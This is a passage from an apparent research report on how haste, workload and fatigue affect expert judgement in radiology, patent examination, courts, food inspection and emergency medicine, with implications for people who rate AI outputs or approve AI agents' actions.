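In the right-hand column, haste makes the choices noisier, but most raters prefer B at every time limit. The preference reverses only when the surface starts to affect raters' choices sooner than the substance does. Haste does much less harm when the polished answer is also the better one. If A led by 2 on the surface and by 3 in substance, 93% of raters would choose it after one minute and 99% after ten. Most of the errors would therefore come from pairs in which the polished answer is worse.

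All the numbers in this model are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Loan specialists who absorbed the substance ten times as fast would be evenly split after 33 seconds. If A's surface lead were more than 3 points, most raters would choose A however long they took. The model also keeps the weight of the surface constant, although a rater who finds an error in a polished answer might start to distrust polish.

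Researchers could replace the invented weights with measured ones. They would need pairs of answers in which polish and correctness vary independently. To make these pairs, they could reformat some answers without changing the content and plant errors in others without changing the style. Experts with no time limit would confirm which answer in each pair is better. The researchers would then randomly assign raters to time limits of, say, one, three and ten minutes, and use their choices to estimate how much weight they give to polish and to correctness at each limit.

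## Which errors increase when radiologists read faster or read more?

Radiologists, like overseers of AI, judge one case after another and try to spot the few that contain a problem. Hospitals record who read which scan and when, and a later test or a second reader sometimes shows whether the radiologist was right. Workloads have also risen sharply in places; on-call work at one large Dutch hospital quadrupled between 2006 and 2020 (Bruls and Kwee, 2020, *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*).

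### Missing a finding or misjudging it

Radiologists make a perceptual error when they overlook a visible abnormality, and an interpretive error when they notice it but draw the wrong conclusion. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total. Brady also cites a collection of 1,269 errors from a US Army medical centre, of which 42% were failures to report something visible. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality but missed a second. Only 9% came from attributing a finding to the wrong cause.

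Hindsight probably inflates the share of errors classed as perceptual, since an abnormality is easier to see once someone knows where it is. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Why we still miss breast cancers* that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible on earlier images, but the reviewers of those images already know there was a cancer.

Radiologists can miss something even when they look directly at it. In an experiment that Brady describes, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan. Of 24 radiologists, 20 didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Eye tracking in *Detection or decision errors?* likewise showed that readers had looked directly at most of the lung nodules on a set of chest X-rays.

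People also stop searching too soon. *Satisfaction of search* gave people 30 seconds to find faces hidden in pictures of forests. They found a faint face less often if the same picture contained an obvious one, largely because they stopped after finding the obvious one. Trained radiologists did the same. A rater who finds a typo in an AI's answer might similarly stop before reaching a wrong dosage.

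In the loan example, a rater makes a perceptual error if they don't notice that the polished answer charges interest on the full £10,000, and an interpretive error if they notice but think loans work that way. More time would probably help more with the perceptual error, because the interpretive error comes from not knowing enough about loans.

### Fewer polyps by the fifth scan

In *Computed tomographic colonography* (2019), Obaro, Plumb and colleagues studied how many scans radiologists read in a day and how long they spent on each. CT colonography produces a large set of images of the colon, which a radiologist searches for cancer and for polyps, growths that can become cancer. Most scans are normal. Seven specialists at two English hospitals read 5,191 scans between 2012 and 2015.

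| | First scan of the day | Fifth scan or later |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported cancer or a polyp of at least 6 mm | 21.7% | 13.7% |
| Endoscopy or surgery confirmed a polyp or cancer | 12.3% | 7.6% |
| Share confirmed among reported cases that had a follow-up test | about 90% | about 90% |

The confirmed detection rate fell by almost 40%. That probably overstates the effect of reading more scans, because radiologists who read many scans a day may find fewer polyps anyway. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between radiologists and hospitals, the odds of a confirmed finding fell by 7% with each successive scan. This would take the rate from 12.3% on the first scan to about 9.5% on the fifth.

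Radiologists who spent longer on normal scans found more polyps. A 16% longer reading time was associated with a 1% higher detection rate, and slower readers' positive reports were no less reliable. But the comparison includes only seven radiologists, so one who was slow and unusually careful could account for much of the association.

The reading times also suggest that haste wasn't the only cause of the decline in detection during the day, which Obaro and colleagues report at both hospitals. At one, the average time per scan fell from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 minutes for the fifth and later ones. At the other, the average time spent on normal scans stayed constant through the day, at about 35 minutes. Fatigue, or boredom after a run of normal scans, fits the decline at the second hospital better than time pressure does.

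### Sensitivity or criterion?

Here a "yes" response means reporting a polyp, so a radiologist who leans towards "normal" is like a rater who leans towards approval. d′ and c cannot be calculated directly from Obaro and colleagues' data. They did not follow up patients whose scans looked normal, so the number of missed polyps is unknown. Even among the 892 positive reports, only 591 led to a follow-up test, and those tests confirmed 534.

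The pattern still rules out some explanations if we assume that a quarter of the patients had a polyp or cancer and that 90% of all positive reports were right, including those nobody tested. Radiologists would then have caught 78% of the affected patients and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the others on the first scan of the day. The table shows how several possible changes would affect those rates by the fifth scan.

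| Possible change by the fifth scan | Scans reported as positive | Positive reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists demand more evidence (only the criterion changes) | 13.7% | 97% |
| Radiologists are worse at telling polyps from normal tissue (only d′ changes) | at least 21% | below 90% |
| Radiologists search less and lose 37% of both correct and false reports | 13.7% | 90% |
| Later patients have fewer polyps | 13.7% | 82% |
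| What Obaro and colleagues observed | 13.7% | about 90% |

A less thorough search fits these results best. A radiologist who doesn't examine part of the colon misses any polyps there, but also doesn't mistake harmless folds there for polyps. d′, which measures how well the radiologist discriminates, would fall from 2.67 to 2.07, and c, which measures the lean towards "normal", would rise from 0.56 to 1.05.

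The evidence for this is not strong. The confidence intervals imply that roughly 85 positive reports from the fifth scan onwards had a follow-up test, so the true share of correct reports could be from about 82% to 95%. Later patients might also have had fewer polyps. Both hospitals read scans in date order, which makes this less likely, but Obaro and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may have read urgent cases first. A drop in follow-up testing doesn't explain the decline, because doctors confirmed a similar share of all positive reports on first scans (57%) and on the fifth and later ones (55%).

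If raters of AI outputs behaved the same way, they would reject fewer outputs as the day went on, but their rejections would be as reliable as before. A company that audited only the rejections would not notice that raters were accepting more wrong outputs.

### An experiment on speed

Unlike the colon study, which compared radiologists as they happened to work, a small experiment controlled reading speed. Five fully qualified radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. The researchers assigned the sets at random. The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed, while the fifth had fewer misses.

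This pilot study is the most direct evidence that speed itself causes missed findings, because the same people read comparable scans at both speeds. But its significance test (p = 0.032) compared 60 readings with 60 others, and the same five people did all of them, so there is less independent evidence than the test implies. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin warn against generalising from studies with so few radiologists and cases. Doubling the speed is also a much bigger change than in the colon study, where reading times at the faster of the two hospitals fell by only about a sixth. And a count of misses alone can't show whether the radiologists became less able to detect findings (sensitivity) or less willing to report them (criterion).

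The effect of haste depends on how hard the abnormality is to see. In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. Viewing time ranged from a quarter of a second to unlimited. Observers usually noticed obvious cancers even in the shortest time, but they sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked. They did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. A chest X-ray is a single image that an expert can largely take in at a glance, whereas a CT scan can contain hundreds of images to scroll through. A long AI answer is more like the CT scan, because a rater can't check a paragraph they haven't reached.

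### Busy shifts

In larger studies, researchers do not control how fast radiologists read. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, analysed 643 errors in more than 250,000 brain, head, neck and spine scans at a US academic hospital. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.60 on shifts of more than 28. When they divided the shifts differently, those with 67 to 90 scans had the highest rate, 3.03. The rate fell to 2.07 above 90 scans, but such shifts were rare.

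Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate the differences. They also didn't adjust for shift length, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours. Some of the busiest shifts may simply have been the longest, which would mix the effect of workload with that of fatigue. Differences in case difficulty probably biased the results in the opposite direction. Radiologists can read more scans when the scans are simple, so the error rate on busy shifts might have been even higher if every shift had contained equally difficult cases.

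Case difficulty can even make slow reading appear to cause errors. In *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, Yee reports on an earlier analysis by Ivanovic's team that linked errors to both busier shifts and longer reading times. Yee presents the delays as a result of the errors, but more likely, hard scans both take longer and lead to more mistakes. Task difficulty would also distort a developer's comparison of raters' error rates with the time they spent on each task, unless the developer assigned time limits at random.

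*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (2019) examines which kind of error radiologists make on busy shifts. Patel, Stanton and colleagues collected 254 errors from about 75,000 scans at another large US hospital and classed 75% of them as perceptual. The shifts compared as follows for the 217 errors with shift records:

| | Perceptual errors | Interpretive errors |
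|---|---|---|
| Scans read per hour | 6.01 | 5.03 |
| Scans read in the whole shift | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| Scans read before the error | 23.5 | 17.9 |
| Length of shift | 7.3 hours | 7.6 hours |

Perceptual errors were thus associated with faster reading and with cases read later, but not with longer shifts. We would expect this pattern if haste mainly makes people overlook things. But Patel and colleagues had no correctly read scans for comparison, so they could measure the share of each kind of error but not how often it occurred. The type of scan could also produce the pattern. Errors on MRI scans were about twice as likely to be interpretive as errors on CT scans, and MRI scans have more sequences to read, so a shift with many MRI scans would probably be slower and have a higher share of interpretive errors even if haste had no effect.

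The odds that an error was interpretive were about twice as high for neuroradiologists with five years' experience or less as for more experienced ones. Patel and colleagues found this only in a comparison they added afterwards, but the result fits the idea that interpretive errors come more from a lack of knowledge than from a lack of time.

The largest study, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), gives weaker evidence on workload than it seems to. It searched the records of a company whose radiologists read scans remotely and found 4,294 major discrepancies among 2,922,377 examinations (0.15%). Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

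A busy shift offers more chances to make a mistake, though, even if the risk per examination never changes. With a constant and small risk, a shift's chance of containing an error is roughly proportional to its size. The average size of shifts with an error would then be

mean + variance / mean = 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 ≈ 121

where 67.6 is the average number of examinations per shift and 60.24 is the standard deviation. The observed figure of 119 is almost exactly what a constant error rate predicts, so the comparison is no evidence that radiologists made more errors per examination on busy shifts. Shifts with errors were also faster, at 13 examinations an hour against 11, but the same objection applies.

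Hanna and colleagues report that errors came on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. If risk and workload were constant throughout a shift, the average would be near the middle. A late rush of cases could explain some of this, but fatigue seems likely to contribute. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a smaller study that compared error rates and not just counts. Ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours produced 8,062 preliminary reports. Major discrepancies affected 2% of the reports from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% of earlier ones.

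### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Breast screening is fast, repetitive work in which cancer is rare, so attention might fade. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, using mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts. Half of the readings took 36 seconds or less. Unlike the colon study, theirs included cancers found within three years of a normal result, so they could estimate both d′ and the criterion.

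As the experts read 200 women's images without a break of 20 minutes or more, their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, but cancer detection did not decline significantly. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell women with cancer from women without it (d′) did not change, but they required more evidence before recalling a woman.

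A finding of "no significant decline" doesn't rule out a modest one. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this amounts to an 8% fall in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. This calculation is rough because the published figures are rounded, but the results are compatible with a loss that would matter to patients.

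The data came from a trial whose protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, predicted that experts would miss more cancers as they worked through a batch. In half of the batches, two experts read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders, so that at least one of them would reach each woman early. Using opposite orders didn't increase detection. Recalls fell over the session whichever order the experts used, so differences between the women don't explain the fall.

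In Norway, the same drift seems to have reduced cancer detection. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million screen readings. Over the first 100 cases in a batch, false alarms fell by 19% and detected cancers by 5%. Faster reading accounted for only an estimated 17% of the fall in detected cancers. A quick form of breast MRI may show a similar pattern. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers tended to raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers in longer batches, and their overall accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans.

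Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in the two countries may have changed in the same way from different starting points. English readers spent longer on each case, and they may have been recalling so many women on slight suspicion that when they later recalled fewer, nearly all the recalls they avoided were false alarms. An overseer who is already lenient has no such surplus of false alarms to cut. Claude Code users already reject very few requests, so if a long run of harmless requests makes them more lenient still, they may approve some requests they should have rejected.

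The English experts also controlled how long each image stayed on the screen and when they took a break, which many raters can't do. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast them with wartime radar operators, who had to catch signals that soon disappeared and whose detection fell after 30 to 45 minutes. They also cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time mainly when bags came quickly. A rater with a countdown timer is closer to these screeners than to the mammogram readers.

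### Nights and late hours

Two recent studies found no increase in errors at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists at a Chinese hospital. Senior colleagues corrected 25.1% of day-shift reports and 21.9% of night-shift reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. Corrections also became less common as a shift went on.

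| Part of shift | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Early day | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Late day | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Early night | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Late night | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Within each shift, corrections fell along with the number of reports per hour, so these results don't show that workload is harmless. A lighter load late at night may have offset the effects of fatigue. But workload can't explain all the variation in correction rates, because the rates were quite different in the early day and early night, when the number of reports per hour was almost the same.

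The measure may also be less reliable at night, because the senior radiologists worked night shifts too and might let more mistakes pass when tired. Wu and colleagues were careful to call what they counted corrections rather than errors. Their overall rate of 23% is about 160 times Hanna's 0.15%, and the gap must partly reflect what each team counted.

Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, had two experts re-read 1,006 X-rays of injured limbs, shoulders and pelvises. The original readers had missed 67 findings and reported 32 that weren't there. Their error rate didn't differ significantly between morning, evening and night, but with only 99 errors across the three shifts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also didn't measure speed or workload.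 The injury's visibility mattered far more than the time of day. Specialists missed 33% of subtle findings and 5% of obvious ones, while trainees missed 51% and 8%.

Other studies did find more errors at night. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study of 10,090 body CT scans read by 32 radiologists in advanced training. They made more errors on night assignments than on daytime ones, though 10 of the 32 made fewer. Their night caseloads were relatively light, so a faster pace is an unlikely cause. The researchers suspected fatigue and disturbed body clocks. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) also found significantly more major discrepancies overnight.

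### Which errors grow with speed and which with hours

Reading faster mainly makes radiologists miss more findings. The experiment at double speed supports this directly, and the neuroradiology and colon studies are consistent with it. The risk is greatest when radiologists must search a lot of material for something subtle. Little evidence suggests that haste makes them misjudge what they have noticed, but researchers have studied this much less.

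Radiologists can also miss more after long hours, even when they don't read faster. The evidence is clearest after about ten hours of work, and for some radiologists at night. Raters may likewise be less accurate in the ninth hour of a shift than in the first, even if they are given plenty of time.

Reading speed and hours spent reading seem to matter little when the abnormality is obvious, or when experts read simple images at their own pace. A fully qualified reader of mammograms can work for an hour or two with little or no loss of detection. Speed and hours may also matter little for AI outputs that a specialist can judge almost at a glance, such as the loan answer.

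Over a screening session, radiologists become more inclined to call scans normal. This matters for people who approve AI actions one at a time, because calling more scans normal corresponds to approving more actions. Pairwise ratings have no direct counterpart to this shift, so haste can favour polished outputs there only by affecting what raters notice and miss. Radiology can't test whether haste favours polish, because scans aren't made to impress the people who read them.

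## What do emergency medicine, patent offices and courts show about the direction of the bias?

Radiologists have to describe any finding they report, but can move straight on to the next scan after calling one normal. This may be one reason why mammogram readers recall fewer women as a session goes on. It also suggests a more general hypothesis, that people making judgements in a hurry favour whichever answer will give them the least trouble, counting both the work of reaching it and writing it up and any consequences if someone challenges it later. If so, a hurried patent examiner would grant the patent, an appeal court would affirm the earlier ruling, a food inspector would pass the kitchen, and an emergency doctor would admit the patient or order another test.

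### Granting patents

The US patent office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements. To reject it, an examiner must find a reason and write it out. An examiner who runs out of time without finding one has to grant the patent.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this rule makes hurried examiners err towards approval. Suppose the chance of finding the flaw in a bad application within *t* hours is 1 − exp(−t/10), and good applications have no flaw to find. Examiners with 20 hours would miss the flaw in 14% of bad applications, and examiners with 10 hours would miss it in 37%. Both would grant every good application, so all the extra mistakes would be false approvals. If examiners instead had to reject every application they couldn't confirm was good, the same shortage of time would lead to wrongful rejections. The direction of the extra mistakes depends only on which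 answer is the default.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested whether real examiners behave like this. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, but each step up in pay grade cuts their allotted time by 10–15%, and those at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that, as their time fell, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them.

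IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports figures from this research, which covered 1.4 million applications. Examiners at grade 14 of the government pay scale had a 29% higher grant rate than examiners at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination times would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

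Experience might explain the difference instead. According to the patent law blog Written Description (2014), Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more patents, apparently not only because of who stays in the job. Following the same examiners over time removes differences between those who stay and those who leave. Because experience builds up gradually while the time allowance drops at each promotion, an increase in grants that coincides with promotions suggests that the shorter allowance is the cause. But a promotion may change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

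We can conclude that the extra patents granted under time pressure are invalid only if we assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

### Affirming rulings and passing kitchens

An appeal court can rely on the lower court's reasoning when it affirms a ruling, but it has to explain what the lower court got wrong when it reverses one. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) studied the effects of a surge of cases from a single federal agency that began reaching the US appeal courts in 2002. Two of these courts took most of the cases, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. The surge barely affected the others.

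Huang looked at civil appeals, which were not part of the surge, and compared the change in the two circuits that received the surge with the change in the rest. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that altered civil appeals equally across the country. The two circuits began to overrule lower courts less often.

This is good evidence that workload affects outcomes, because the extra cases had an outside cause and hit some courts much harder than others. But litigants may also have reacted to the congestion. If people with strong cases settled to avoid a long wait, the court would reverse less often even if its judges decided cases the same way as before. The result also doesn't show that decisions got worse, because judges who defer more to lower courts leave more errors uncorrected but may also overturn fewer correct rulings.

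By contrast, an analysis of the Sixth Circuit in the National Law Review found that caseload pressure had probably not affected how the judges decided cases on the merits, and that faster decisions might even be associated with more reversals. The analysis describes its conclusions as tentative. It also covers a single court whose workload grew over many years, which makes it weaker evidence than data from a sudden surge that did not affect most courts.

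Food inspectors have to write up every violation they cite, and may have to argue about it with the owner. Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants as the day goes on*, inspectors cited an average of 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection of the day. If this compounds, an inspector would cite about 12% fewer violations on the fifth visit than on the first.

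The Counter attributes the decline to fatigue. But when an inspection might keep them past the end of their shift, inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations than on the first visit of the day. That is closer to time pressure, because an inspector who finishes quickly gets to go home. Both comparisons assume that inspectors don't visit the dirtiest kitchens first.

Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* also reports that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with worse compliance. This effect has nothing to do with time, and it moved inspectors away from the easy answer. A rater who has just seen a terrible AI answer may likewise be stricter with the next one, however much time they have.

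### Moving patients through an emergency department

Emergency doctors can send a patient home, admit them, order a test or keep them under observation. Sending the patient home may take the least work, but it is the hardest choice to defend if the patient dies. The choice that saves the most work is therefore different from the one that is easiest to defend. Doctors can also change how often they test or admit patients without making more or fewer mistakes.

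In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan (2018) found that emergency physicians accepted fewer patients as the end of their shift approached, and spent less time but more money on those they did accept. They seem to have used hospital resources, presumably tests and admissions, in place of their own attention. Because they accepted fewer patients, those they accepted may not have been typical, and higher spending doesn't show whether the care was better or worse.

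England's four-hour target put pressure on whole hospitals. From 2004, they had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The requirement fell to 95% in late 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, roughly twice what it earned for treating an average patient.

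All English hospitals adopted the four-hour target together, so Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, could not compare hospitals with and without it. Instead, they used the large spike in the number of patients who left the department at almost exactly four hours. From the waiting times of patients who left before three hours or after about six and a half, they estimated how many would have left at each point in between without the target. They then compared admissions and deaths among patients who left between three and four hours with the numbers expected for the same mix of patients.

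| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department, for affected patients | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Tests and scans per patient | 0.1 more (4.6%) |
| Chance of admission | 4.6 percentage points higher (12.2%) |
| Length of hospital stay and number of procedures | no significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points lower (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | 3.1% lower |

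The estimates assume that doctors did not choose which patients to speed up based on how ill they were. The patients' ages and predicted risk of death support this. The patients who moved faster had slightly worse medical histories, but that would make the true reduction in deaths larger than estimated.

Under the four-hour target, doctors more often made the convenient choice of admitting a patient, which stops the clock. The extra admissions brought little extra hospital care, so Gruber and colleagues think many of them simply served to meet the target. Yet fewer patients died, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* puts the reduction at about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

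Shorter waits probably explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Deaths fell most among patients with severe diagnoses, whose waits shortened the most but whose admissions rose no more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much as on other days. Deaths from cancer, where an hour's delay should matter little, did not fall significantly. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than five million patients in England that also linked long waits to deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours.

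The four-hour target helped patients, but it differs from a rater's time budget because the clock started when the patient arrived and so included waiting time. Shorter waits for treatment accounted for 48% of the time saved. Shorter treatment in the department accounted for another 45%, but Gruber and colleagues couldn't tell whether doctors spent less time with each patient. A developer would set a similar limit by giving a batch of labels a deadline and hiring enough raters to meet it, rather than by putting a three-minute timer on every answer.

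Hurry can also lead doctors to test less. Emergency physicians' colleagues change often, so *Haste or Waste?* (Silver, 2020) could compare the same doctor's work in different groups. In groups that made them work faster, doctors ordered fewer tests and spent less money, and more of their patients died. But doctors who generally spent more time and money than others didn't get better results. If the same holds for raters, a company looking for its worst labels would need to know which raters were working faster than their own normal pace, not just which were fastest.

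### Wrong diagnoses and tired doctors' notes

Experiments with written cases measure correctness directly, because the researchers know the right diagnosis. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) gave eight cases to 42 senior internal medicine trainees in Saudi Arabia. After each case, the computer told a randomly chosen group that they were behind schedule, whatever their actual pace.

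The hurried group averaged 96 seconds per case and scored 0.33 for accuracy, while the unhurried group averaged 152 seconds and scored 0.51, on a scale where 1 means that every diagnosis was right. At these rates, both groups would earn about 12 points per hour for correct diagnoses, but the hurried group would lose about 25 points per hour to errors and the unhurried group about 12.

Two other experiments found no such effect. Alqahtani describes an earlier trial with 37 trainees, in which the 18 in the time-pressure group saw bars that suggested they were behind schedule, but not the written warnings. They barely sped up, and their accuracy was almost the same as the control group's, at 0.80 against 0.81 on straightforward cases and 0.25 against 0.26 on complex ones. The bars created little time pressure, so the trial is weak evidence about its effects.

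The other null result, from Norman and colleagues, is more informative. Trainees asked to be quick spent about 30% less time than those asked to be careful, but both groups got 44–45% of the diagnoses right. Monteiro and colleagues replicated this with emergency physicians and trainees. Alqahtani suggests that the instructions put less pressure on participants because they stressed accuracy as well as speed. The cases may also have been so hard that extra time helped little. In the 2016 experiment, time pressure reduced accuracy only when cases were not too difficult and doctors had intermediate expertise, but the researchers found this by splitting a small sample into subgroups afterwards.

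In Alqahtani, Rotgans and Mamede (2018), *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, 75 trainees worked on written cases, and those under time pressure did worse, reported more stress and came up with fewer possible diagnoses. This suggests that people consider fewer alternatives when they hurry, which fits Kruglanski's account of why people settle on a first impression. These experiments can't show a drift towards the answer that takes the least effort, though, because a wrong diagnosis in them doesn't lean towards yes or no.

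Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, looked for signs of fatigue in notes from 129,228 visits to one emergency department. They trained a statistical model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. Given one note of each kind, the model would correctly pick out the busy doctor's note about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Busy doctors' notes were more predictable and used slightly more words expressing certainty, such as "clear" and "never".

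Hsu and colleagues then examined 1,017 tests for heart attack. The share that came back positive did not vary significantly with the number of days a doctor had worked, but it fell by 18% for each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score that the model gave a note. The published version, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), puts the fall at 19%. They argue that the score measures fatigue better than days worked do, since a doctor can be exhausted on the first shift of the week.

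The score may also reflect the patient. Someone with an unremarkable story may produce a predictable note and a negative test even when the doctor isn't tired. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for the main complaint and the patient's demographics, but these broad categories can't capture every difference. Notes about Black and Hispanic patients scored higher, although their doctors had not worked more days. Notes written by a language model, which doesn't get tired, scored 74% higher than those written by doctors.

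Even if tired doctors do order tests that come back positive less often, the reason isn't clear. They may test more people on slight suspicion, which would be a change of criterion, or they may be worse at choosing whom to test. The share of positive tests also doesn't include heart attacks in untested patients.

### Do hurried judges choose the cheapest answer?

| Case | Source of pressure | Cheapest answer | What happened | Does it fit? |
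|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Less time after promotion | Grant | More grants | Yes |
| Two flooded appeal courts | Surge of other cases | Affirm | Fewer reversals | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | Growing caseload | Affirm | Probably no change, perhaps more reversals | No |
| Food inspectors late in the day | Fatigue, wish to finish | Cite nothing | Fewer violations cited | Yes, but only partly about time |
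| Food inspectors after a bad kitchen | None | Cite nothing | More violations cited | No |
| Emergency doctors near the end of a shift | Wish to finish | Test or admit | Less time, higher spending | Probably |
| England's four-hour target | Fines and managers | Admit | More admissions and fewer deaths | Yes |
| Emergency doctors with fast colleagues | Colleagues' pace | Test or admit | Fewer tests and more deaths | No |
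| Tired doctors' notes | Fatigue | Test | Fewer positive tests | Unclear |
| Written diagnoses | False warnings | None | More errors | Can't tell |

The hypothesis works best when one answer is the default and the other needs written reasons. This is true of patent examination and of the courts flooded with cases, and both studies isolate the effect of time or workload fairly convincingly. But both measured which way decisions leaned without an independent record of which decisions were right, so they can't separate a lower standard of proof from a weaker ability to spot problems.

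In emergency medicine, the hypothesis is too flexible. If hurried doctors order more tests, we can say that testing was the easy answer, and if they order fewer, that sending patients home was. Silver's result counts against the version that predicts more testing, but someone could still save the hypothesis by redefining the easy answer to fit the data. A fair test would identify the easy answer beforehand, for example by timing how long each answer takes to record and counting how often anyone challenges it.

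The four-hour target also shows that a shift towards the convenient answer doesn't always make results worse. Doctors admitted more patients than they otherwise would have, but the benefit of shorter waits seems to have outweighed any harm from the extra admissions.

### What carries over to people who judge AI outputs

The hypothesis applies most directly to people who approve an AI agent's actions. Approving takes a click and lets the work continue, while refusing interrupts it and may require an explanation. A rater who passes or fails individual answers is in a similar position if only a fail needs a written reason. We expect both to approve more often when they are short of time.

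Choosing either answer in a pairwise comparison takes one click, but one answer may be easier to defend. A rater who has to justify a choice can write "clearer and more detailed" after a glance at the layout, but has to find an error before writing "the interest calculation is wrong". Choosing the polished answer would then take less effort. This is an inference from studies in other fields, none of which compared a polished option with a correct one.

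The share of approvals that are bad also depends on how common bad cases are. In the patent model, hurried examiners miss 37% of bad applications and unhurried ones miss 14%. If half of all applications are bad, 27% of the patents that hurried examiners grant are bad, compared with 12% for unhurried examiners. If only 1% of an AI agent's requests are bad and reviewers miss them at the same rates, 1,000 approvals would include about four bad ones from hurried reviewers and one from unhurried reviewers. A small audit could easily miss this difference, even though a single bad action might delete a company's files.

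Judges, doctors and patent examiners are trained specialists, while some raters have had to assess medical or legal answers outside their expertise. If Alqahtani's tentative finding about difficulty holds, time limits would most impair the judgments of raters who know enough to find a mistake but need time to do so.

Professionals are also more likely than raters to hear about their errors. A patient may return sicker, or a competitor may challenge a patent in court. Such feedback can be slow and patchy, but a rater who misses a wrong dosage will probably never know. Professionals may also have to answer for individual decisions, and in Kruglanski's experiments, people relied less on first impressions when they expected to account for their judgement. Some raters have to answer mainly for their speed, which could make them rely on first impressions more.

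Patent applications and legal briefs are closer to AI outputs than X-rays and symptoms are, because lawyers write them to persuade the person who reads them. But a lawyer learns slowly, from a limited number of decisions, while RLHF can use thousands of raters' verdicts to change the model that writes every later answer. Training may therefore make a flaw that hurried raters overlook more common without anyone noticing, whereas one that hurried patent examiners overlook becomes more common only if applicants notice and exploit it.

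## Do time limits change how people judge AI outputs?

Few experiments vary how long people have to judge something an AI produced. In most of those that do, a program suggests an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. In some of them, people in a hurry accept more wrong suggestions, particularly if they see the suggestion before working out an answer themselves. Nobody seems to have tested whether haste makes people prefer polished answers to correct ones. Two studies of reading comprehension help answer the more basic question of how much people miss when a text is too long to read in the time they have.

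### Skimming a long text

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. Five readers answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked, but then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose. A separate group of three to five people read the whole text without a time limit.

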